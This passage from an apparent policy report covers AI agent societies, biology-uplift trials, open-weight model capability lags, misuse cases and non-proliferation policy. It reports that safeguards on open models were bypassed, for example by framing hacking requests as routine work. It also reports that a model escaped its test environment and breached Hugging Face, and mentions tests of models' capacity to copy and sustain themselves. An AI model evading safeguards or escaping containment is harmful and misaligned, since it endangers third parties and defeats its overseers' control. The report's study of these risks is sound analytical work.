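The longest of these experiments, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), ran for 15 days. It put ten agents in each of five simulated towns, which differed only in the agents' underlying model. Each town had a constitution, a town hall and a police station. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but nobody enforced them. Agents died if they ran out of energy or the others voted to delete them.

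| Model | Agents alive at the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 58 proposals, 332 votes and no crimes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crime kept rising throughout |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | Crime rose quickly, then levelled off |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; everyone dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little violence, but no working government |

Akkil and colleagues show one run per town and say that repeat runs went much the same way. They also found that a model could behave differently in the mixed town than among copies of itself, so testing each model separately may not reveal how a mixed population will behave.

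Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the town, filled it with Grok agents and ran it 79 times under various rules. Results varied a lot even under identical rules, so findings from any single town should be treated with caution. Punishment didn't reform offenders. In one of the studies, half of the punished agents' next crimes came within a simulated hour of the punishment. A single agent, whose instructions encouraged crime, committed at least 86 per cent of the crimes in that study. Deterrence was only partly effective. When proof of guilt was more certain, the other agents committed less crime, but the main offender's behaviour didn't change.

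Blocking crimes in advance worked much better. When software checked every action before it took effect, strict rules stopped all crime. But the result depended on who did the checking. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one run the central checkpoint. When that organisation cheated, its agents got away with 71 crimes. The same cheating produced no crimes in ten runs when every organisation checked a shared record for itself.

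Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that rules can hold without a central authority. However, the three researchers designed the system they tested, and their agents had no way to attack it. The method also depends on every action passing through the shared record. That may be realistic for payments or contracts between companies' agents, but someone growing a germ in a private laboratory wouldn't use the record.

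### What artificial societies leave out

In nearly all of these experiments, one team runs all the agents and can switch them off, so there is a central overseer even when the agents don't have one inside the game. If advanced AI were widely distributed, agents would have different owners, some of whom would change their models or instructions to gain an advantage.

The stakes are also artificial, since nobody really loses anything when an agent loses all its fish. Anthropic's *Project Deal* is a partial exception, because agents bought and sold employees' real belongings without asking the owners to approve each deal, but the stakes were still small. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), few studies have observed agents trading with each other in a live market.

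The experiments also leave out real law and property. In the real world, a company whose agent fixes prices can be taken to court, and an owner who loses money can switch to another model. The agents in the simulated town held credits invented by the experimenters, which couldn't buy real assets such as a data centre. A simulated society could collapse within the fifteen days, but that was too short a time for people to notice a pattern of harm, pass a law and enforce it. Outside the experiments, courts and reputations could restrain agents, but larger rewards could also lead them to do more harm. The experiments therefore show that certain failures are possible, but they are much weaker evidence of how often those failures would happen.

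### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do risky biology. It randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best AI models of the time, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus common in gene therapy research.

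Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

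So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, but it does rule out the most dramatic effects of the models tested. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists, who expected completion rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). AI did seem to help people get started. Those who had it were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked in the trial, though they didn't finish more often.

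AI helps novices much more when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study had 57 participants and covered eight sets of test questions and programming tasks. Scale AI adds that nearly 90 per cent of participants said the models' safeguards posed no meaningful barrier to getting sensitive information. If so, hosted models differed less from open models without safeguards than their developers intended.

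The UK's AI Security Institute also found a large effect. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. Such a plan is much less useful to someone who can't keep cells alive, which may explain much of the gap between these results and Hong's. The institute also reports that AI models are improving rapidly on tests of whether they could copy and sustain themselves without an owner.

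### Why a null result expires

People disagree about why chatbots helped the novices in Hong's trial so little. Better chatbots would make little difference if the novices mainly lacked hands-on skill, but the next generation could help much more if the problem was bad advice from the chatbots.

For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) read the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, including about which materials to use. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice. This removes one of the reasons for the original result, though it doesn't prove that today's novices would succeed, since following good advice still takes practice.

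Current models still make many mistakes in this area. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning laboratory work with DNA, GPT-6 Astra produced an acceptable plan for 27 per cent of the tasks. With ten attempts at each, it solved 36 of the 50 tasks. But a novice would have to pick a good plan out of the ten, and novices are bad at spotting errors.

Careful trials can hardly keep up with new models. Hong's participants finished in August 2025, but the paper did not appear until February 2026. A co-author, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), notes that in-depth studies often don't fit commercial release cycles.

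Computer security has the same problem. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial, which ended in January 2026, of AI help for 157 people below expert level. Results can differ greatly between models. When Anthropic had teams of 45 agents look for software flaws so that they could be fixed, the team running Mythos Preview found 266 and the team running Opus 4.8 found 41.

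### From success rates to capable actors

In Sotos's survival model, civilisation's median lifetime is inversely proportional to E, the number of people able to end it. If AI multiplied E by 1.42, the median in his example with 3,000 biologists would fall from 231 years to about 163. At the ends of Hong's range, 0.74 and 2.62, the median would be about 312 and 88 years.

But an attack takes more than one step, and help can compound. If it needed three steps and AI independently multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, the number of capable people would rise by a factor of 2.9. At the top of the range, the factor would be 18. Righetti, a senior author on the trial, had assumed an elevenfold rise in a scenario where future AI coaches people through the whole process. The trial provides no evidence that models from 2025 came close to that, but its results don't rule out an increase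 that large if the effects multiply across steps.

Small trials can also miss rare successes that matter in a large population. Suppose AI enabled one novice in a thousand to do the whole job. In a trial with 77 AI-assisted novices, there would be a 93 per cent chance that nobody succeeded, yet ten million such novices would include 10,000 who could do it.

Success in the trial, however, doesn't show that a participant could end civilisation. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and all the materials, and didn't ask them to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would also have to avoid getting caught and find a germ capable of causing a catastrophe. Because the participants were novices, the trial also doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who have fewer steps left to learn. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*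 (2025) argues that researchers should also study how much AI helps groups, because the threat may come from a group or an institution.

### Testing an open model before release

A developer about to publish a model's weights can't wait a year for a trial, so it may try to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the attacker's role and trained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking.

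Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is a much better test than asking an unmodified model dangerous questions and counting its refusals, because attackers can remove the refusals. But OpenAI tested the model's answers rather than what people could do with them, and it had a commercial interest in the outcome. Comparing each new model with those already available can also miss a cumulative increase. If ten releases each raised the number of capable people by 10 per cent, each would look marginal, but together they would multiply that number by 2.6.

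An open model's test results can become outdated even though the released weights stay the same, because people keep inventing better training methods and tools to connect to a model. They can apply these to a copy they downloaded years earlier. If such advances made gpt-oss dangerous, OpenAI could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

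## What open-weight AI models show so far

Today's open-weight models are the nearest real case of AI widely distributed without central oversight, though a mild one. The further they trail the frontier, the more time defenders have to prepare before everyone can download models with today's frontier abilities.

### How researchers measure the lag

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which people can use only through their developers, researchers take an open model's test score and look up when a closed model first matched it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a general index of AI ability. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December nobody had published a better open model,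 so the lag had grown to 93 days.

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, and then it drops. The average lag over time is therefore longer than the lag at release. If each new open model arrived 64 days behind the frontier and stayed the best open model for 120 days, the average lag would be 64 + 120/2 = 124 days, or about four months.

The measured gap also depends on which scores count. *How far behind are open models?*, a study posted on an internet forum, sets a series of score levels on each of 17 benchmarks, usually five percentage points apart. For each level, it measures the time between the first closed model to pass it and the first open model to do so. One strong open model can be the first to pass several levels at once, including some that closed models passed long before. A reader of the study gave the example of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model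 from April 2026, on a reasoning test. It might have matched closed models from five months earlier, but it would also have been the first open model to pass lower levels that closed models had reached eight or nine months earlier. The study would count all of these gaps, while Raschka's method would record only the five months.

Both methods look backwards. They can't show how long open models will take to match today's frontier, because those clocks are still running.

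### The estimates and why they differ

Epoch AI's own general index is the basis for the estimates in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (Emberson, 2025) and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a separate Epoch index of hacking ability.

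Two government institutes have also run tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 70 short hacking tasks and several "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science and mathematics.

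| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Emberson, October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General, GLM-5.2 only | About 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro only | 2 months at release, 3 months a month later |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
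| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The two figures for hacking conflict less than they seem to. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that GLM-5.3, then the best open model, scored about the same as the best closed models from six to seven months before. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights in August, so the lag at release was nearer five months, which is within AISI's range. That lag also fits *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compare GLM-5.3's ability to build complete attacks with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had announced in April.

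Lags also vary from skill to skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's own tests, in which GLM-5.3 beat the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws but trailed both at turning flaws into attacks. The difference was larger for Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it did not reach the most serious stage of an attack, control of the target, in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it in 20 on average. An index averages over such differences, so an overall lag of a few months can hide an inability to carry out the most damaging step.

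The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this weakness to a US government adviser's accusation that Moonshot trained Kimi on answers from Anthropic's models. The explanation is plausible, since a hosted model that refuses to help with attacks gives few answers about them to train on. If it is right, refusals by closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones.

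Contamination probably explains much of the difference between results on public and private benchmarks. Developers train models on internet text that includes the questions and answers of public tests, and some tune their models to do well on those tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, CAISI found GLM-5.2 only 6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (75 against 81 per cent). On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 was 36 points behind (42 against 78). Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on the private test it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6. The two tests require different work, so contamination may not account for the whole difference.

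Private benchmarks also have biases, several of which exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, where faulty setups can lower the scores. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in one of the supposedly private tests. But the forum study speculates that the lag is even longer on real jobs than on private benchmarks, because closed developers get more feedback from business customers and depend less on benchmark scores. Public benchmarks therefore understate the lag on unfamiliar work, but nobody knows by how much.

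Unreleased models make the true lag longer. Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model that is four months behind the public frontier is seven months behind the company. The extra time helps defenders only if the company shares the model with them. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with selected organisations, and Fasano and colleagues say these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar.

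It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing or shrinking. On hacking, it has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. In the forum study, the general lag was shortest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, and has grown since. Only a handful of models take the lead, so a single unusually good release can change the trend. Epoch AI's figure rose from three months to four, which is too small a change to mean much.

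More recently, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that open-weight models' lag in hacking has stayed roughly the same since July, while their ability has risen. For safety, the level of ability matters more than the lag. Open-weight models could stay five months behind for years and still become far more dangerous, because the frontier is advancing.

### Who publishes the leading models and who can run them

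Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. In early December 2026 the best American one was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports on usage at OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text there had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they are a poor measure of how popular open models are overall.

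Anyone may download the largest models, but few people can run them at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes of memory. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips including the Nvidia H200, which holds 141 gigabytes. Kimi K3 would need at least 20 H200s, and GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, needs at least six. A gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes could hold about 1 per cent of Kimi K3. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would halve the memory needed, but usually lowers quality somewhat.

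Home users can run only smaller models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (August 2025) reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A new ability may therefore reach a well-equipped organisation about five months after it appears at the frontier, and a hobbyist's computer some months after that.

Renting removes most of this delay. If a data-centre chip rents for $3 an hour, 20 of them cost $60 an hour. People can also pay a hosting company by the amount of text the model processes. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt to break into a simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models they matched. But rental and hosting companies could refuse customers, so people who rent are not completely free of oversight.

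Nobody has counted how many people can run a leading model in full privacy. The hardware requirements suggest that most are in companies, universities, governments and well-funded criminal groups. Even professionals report difficulties. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the most commonly named challenge with open models was high infrastructure or computing costs, at 27 per cent, while 23 per cent named the complexity of deployment.

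Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, but often they don't need to. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused to develop an attack when the request looked like ordinary technical work. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. That comparison favours Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. But AISI also says that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open models.

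### Misuse

Public reports contain few cases of serious harm in which attackers clearly relied on an open-weight model. The closest case is from August 2026, when researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. "Open-source" can refer to an agent's model or to the software around it, so it is unclear from the report whether the attackers used an open-weight model.

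*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, describes suspected Chinese actors who used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country that month. If this was the same campaign and a state was behind it, it is weak evidence about wide distribution, because a state has other ways to get capable AI.

Several better-known cases involved closed models. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had done nearly all of the hacking in a large espionage campaign. In July 2026, an AI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls this "OpenAI's breach". Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026)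 cites New York Times reporting that Boko Haram, a militant group in Nigeria, uses AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks.

Closed models may account for most known misuse because they are better and easier to use, but their misuse is also easier to discover because companies can monitor their own services. If investigators discovered half of all serious misuse of closed models but only 5 per cent of serious misuse of open ones, ten known cases with closed models and one with an open model would imply 20 actual cases of each.

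Experiments show what attackers could do with open models, but they are not evidence of real attacks. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that a browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built working attacks for about $1,000 each. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on AISI's simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. However, the network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way in.

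In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, a November analysis for the United Nations disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Lopez Conte (2026) sees a growing risk that open-source AI will spread among malicious non-state groups, and says that policy has not kept up. UNIDIR began a project on this problem in 2025, first to map how such groups could get AI and then to look for policy responses. Lopez Conte's warning is a judgement about the future, so it doesn't count as another verified incident.

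The events of October 2026 are harder to classify. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a flood of newly disclosed critical software flaws that people began to call "Black October", and sees it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. But flaws can be disclosed without being used in an attack, and they have to be found before they can be fixed. The number of disclosures also doesn't show whether people found the flaws with open models, closed models or neither. Lambert also mentions a large suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but considers the industry a poor indicator because such thefts were already common.

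### Benefits

People have less reason to hide benefits than crimes, so the public record of benefits is probably more complete than the record of crimes. Mozilla describes East African farmers who use their phones to identify cassava diseases, even without a signal, because the model runs on the phone itself. A Swiss consortium used public supercomputers to build a national model, then published everything, including the data and training code. Users of such models don't depend on a foreign company's prices or on its decision to keep offering a product.

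Open models also help people defend software. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old. These figures come from the developer and don't show how many of the flaws have been fixed.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about the organisations they have in mind, because Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack, while most hospitals and town councils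 don't.

### Why there has been no catastrophe

Open-weight models have not caused a catastrophe so far. This may be because they are not yet capable enough, because defences are working, or because too little time has passed.

Limited ability is the most likely reason that open-weight models have not led to any known biological attacks. In Hong and colleagues' trial, novices with the best AI of mid-2025 were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than novices without it. Newer models give better advice, so this explanation could stop being true without anyone noticing. It is already weaker for hacking. In July, Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models. By November, people could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable at attacking simulated networks to Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June.

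If defences are the reason, there should be signs of them at work, such as failed attacks and urgent repairs. This is roughly what happened with software in October. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency responders were under strain, and takes this as a sign of the system working. But responders already under strain may not cope with a much larger workload. There is no comparable public record of foiled biological plots that depended on open models, so there is little reason to credit defences for the lack of a biological attack.

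By early December, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only about three months. A group that began a year of laboratory work on the day of release would not finish until August 2027. How little three months without a catastrophe can prove can be illustrated with a simple calculation. Suppose the three explanations are equally likely at first, and the yearly risk of catastrophe is zero if the models aren't capable enough, 1 per cent if defences work, and 30 per cent if the danger is real and people have merely been lucky so far.

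| Explanation | Probability at first | After 3 months without a catastrophe | After 5 years without a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models aren't capable enough | 33% | 34% | 47% |
| Defences work | 33% | 34% | 45% |
| Too little time has passed | 33% | 31% | 8% |

Three months without serious harm from open-weight models is little evidence about why none has occurred. Five years without it would make luck an unlikely explanation, but would not show whether the models were too weak to cause serious harm or good defences had prevented it. The difference matters because good defences might also work against stronger models released later. To find out which explanation is right, researchers need other evidence, such as tests of what the models can do and counts of attacks that defenders have stopped.

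Older open models have a longer record, but it is evidence about weaker models. DeepSeek published R1 nearly two years ago. Even if the risk had been constant since then, the absence of a catastrophe would only rule out a yearly risk of catastrophe above about 80 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

Open-weight models have also been released while most other forms of oversight remain in place. Police investigate crimes, banks report suspicious payments, and defenders often get the strongest models first. Experience so far is therefore better evidence of how society copes under these conditions when open models trail the best ones by a few months than of what would happen if everyone got the most capable AI at once. Each stronger release also needs fresh evidence, and by early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available to download for only one month.

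## Policy analyses of restricting the spread

Nobody can take back Kimi K3.1 Pro now that people have downloaded it. A government that wants to keep a dangerous AI capability from most people has to act before anyone publishes a model that has it. Analysts call this approach non-proliferation, a term from nuclear policy. The most far-reaching argument for it comes from the vulnerable world hypothesis.

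### Ways to stabilise a vulnerable world

Bostrom sees four general ways to protect a civilisation from a technology that would otherwise destroy it: holding back the technology, changing what people want, policing individuals so closely that hardly any attack gets past the planning stage, and creating global governance that can restrain states.

He expects little from the first two, restricting invention and changing people's motives. Halting invention everywhere would itself be a catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate forever. Dropping a few lines of research makes more sense. For example, laser isotope separation enriches uranium with less energy and a smaller plant, but slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for making bombs easier to build. Changing motives works best while few people have the means to do harm. If only biologists in one type of laboratory can use a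 new discovery, screening job applicants there could lower the risk for several years.

Bostrom also suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Hosted AI models already work this way, whereas releasing a model's weights is like selling the machine.

To illustrate preventive policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. At about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Encryption would offer no protection, because the cameras could see the wearer's screen. They could also see someone using a downloaded AI model, so the system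 would restore oversight without controlling the models.

Accuracy may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters among eight billion people, the system could wrongly pick out at most one innocent person in 10,000 to stay within that ratio. If it wrongly picked out one in 1,000, which would still be very good for a prediction of human behaviour, eight million innocent people would go to prison.

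Policing would also have to cover every country. If one person can start a pandemic that kills billions, a state that refuses to watch its citizens endangers everyone, as a failed state does when it shelters pirates. Domestic policing doesn't stop governments from attacking each other, so Bostrom adds global governance. By his argument, a single superpower that could impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

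Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority crush unusual ways of life, and make people bland and guarded. He also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a bad enough ideology or interest group captured it, people might never get the chance to show that there was a better way. He doesn't say whether the protection these measures offer is worth the dangers.

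He does argue that waiting for a clear threat is risky, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread in days. Treaties can take even longer. During the Cold War, all sides accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, and getting rid of most of the weapons would have saved over ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. He raises the possibility of building the surveillance system early and leaving it mostly unused. That would save time in an emergency, but a would-be dictator could also put the system to use sooner.

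### Controlling chips, weights and services

Hendrycks and colleagues propose something much narrower. They want to keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, which they think is in every state's interest, and they suggest three kinds of control:

- Compute security: governments keep track of advanced AI chips, watch shipments for smuggling, and require features that reveal a chip's location.
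- Information security: developers protect the weights of their best models from spies, thieves and their own employees.
- AI security: companies that offer AI as a service detect and refuse dangerous requests, as DNA suppliers do with orders for known pathogens.

Protecting weights and screening requests achieve little once somebody publishes a comparable model. Controlling chips is still useful after that. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to the uranium of the nuclear age, though the comparison works much better for training a model than for running one. If a data-centre chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^25 operations, roughly half of what GPT-4 is estimated to have taken, would keep 800 chips busy for a year. Running GLM-5.2 takes about six chips, which fit in one server. A government could plausibly notice 800 missing chips but would struggle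 to notice six, so chip controls can limit who creates advanced models much more than who uses them.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" to manage rivalry between states. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, in the extreme case, by destroying data centres. This threat is meant to deter any state from trying. To make the threat less likely to start a war, the paper recommends agreeing in advance on how responses would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see what happens inside them.

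The United States seriously considered such an attack in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear programme. But the threat of attack works only against projects that are large enough to find and have an owner to deter. It does not work against thousands of people running a downloaded model, and falling training costs would gradually make new projects too small to find.

### The case for a monopoly

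Choussat, who doubts that society can afford to defend itself against every AI-designed weapon, thinks only a monopoly can work. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence will make it possible to design cheap weapons that nobody can defend against.
2. Training such an AI gets cheaper every year, so ever more people will be able to do it.
3. Threats of retaliation can restrain a few owners of these weapons but not a great many.
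4. Somebody must therefore stop the weapons from spreading before they become cheap, and that takes an authority with a decisive advantage over everyone else.

Choussat expects the American and Chinese governments to take over their countries' leading AI projects, then use their lead to deny dangerous AI to everybody else, perhaps by seizing the whole supply chain. The public could still use AI that the two governments had made safe, such as a superhuman medical researcher that can't help with biological weapons. Enforcement would be more intrusive and less effective the longer the governments waited.

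The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it depends mostly on the first premise, which remains unproven. Even if such a weapon is possible, enforcing a monopoly on AI would require the two governments to find every secret project for as long as the weapon remained possible.

Choussat also suggests that most people could live well under such a monopoly. With superintelligence, looking after everybody would cost a tiny share of the rulers' wealth, so only a few rulers would need even a mild preference for other people's welfare. The others couldn't easily overrule them, because each side would hold weapons that make fighting ruinous, as North Korea's do today. If each of ten rulers had an independent 30 per cent chance of being kind enough, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one was.

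However, rulers who rise through the same struggle probably resemble one another, so if one is unkind, the others are more likely to be too. Peace would depend on mutual threats of devastation, with the same danger of false alarms as between any armed rivals. And people who live well only because a ruler wishes it have no remedy if that ruler or a successor decides otherwise. Choussat offers all this as a question rather than a settled view, and would prefer to guarantee everyone's welfare and political rights from the start.

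### What a monopoly could cost

One way to assess a monopoly on advanced AI is to compare the risk of catastrophe it might remove with the risk that it becomes a tyranny. If AI without central oversight carried a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of devastating civilisation, the risk over a century would be about 10 per cent. A monopoly that removed this risk but had a 20 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny would be the worse option for anyone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the risk over a century would be 63 per cent, and the same monopoly would be the better option. People who disagree about monopoly may therefore value freedom equally and differ only in how dangerous they think distributed AI is.

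However, the two outcomes may not be equally bad, because civilisation could recover from devastation as Bostrom defines it, while a regime with perfect surveillance and no foreign rivals might never fall. The risk from a monopoly also builds up over time. If a world authority had a 1 per cent chance each year of being taken over by a tyrant whom nobody could remove, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding this for a century.

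A milder proposal is to merge the leading Western AI companies into a single project. This would end the race between them and leave fewer places to steal weights from. If each of five companies has a 5 per cent chance per year of having its best model stolen, the chance that all five avoid theft for three years is 46 per cent. For one project with the same yearly chance, it is 86 per cent. But one project holding everybody's best work would also attract more spies. If that raised its yearly chance of theft to 25 per cent, its chance of avoiding theft for three years would be only 42 per cent, slightly worse than for the five companies.

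A merger's effect on racing is also uncertain. It would stop American companies from racing one another, but China might see a national project as a bid for dominance and speed up. A merger would more clearly concentrate power. Customers couldn't switch to a competitor, employees who objected to the project's conduct would have nowhere similar to work, and few outsiders could check its safety claims. Barak's warning that restricted access concentrates power and hides progress applies strongly here. A merger could still make sense if theft were the main danger and a government could show that one site would be much more secure than five, but neither condition is obviously true.

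### Nuclear weapons and cryptography

Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for people who favour restriction. The United States spent 0.4 per cent of its GDP on the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after Hiroshima. Spies helped, but Bostrom cites a historian's view that without them the Soviets would have needed only another year or two. More than 80 years after the first bomb, only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties and inspections. But nuclear weapons are much easier to restrict than AI, because making the plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb requires large, conspicuous plants.

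Cryptography is the best precedent for people who think restriction is futile. The US government used to class strong encryption software as a weapon, so exporting it required a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, which the software rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. The government gave up most of the controls in 2000.

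The controls also made law-abiding people less safe. American companies sold foreigners web browsers with 40-bit instead of 128-bit keys. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the domestic version had 2^88 times as many for an attacker to try. In 1995 a French student broke one of the short keys in eight days. Twenty years later, researchers found that many websites still accepted weak keys from the export era, which left them open to attack.

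| | Nuclear weapons | Cryptography | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Plutonium or enriched uranium | None | Many chips to train a model, few to run one |
| Cost of another copy | Very high | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Who can make it | States | One skilled programmer | A few companies, and more as costs fall |
| Use in ordinary business | Little | Essential | Large and growing |
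| Result of controls | Nine states in over 80 years | Failed within about ten years of PGP | Not yet known |

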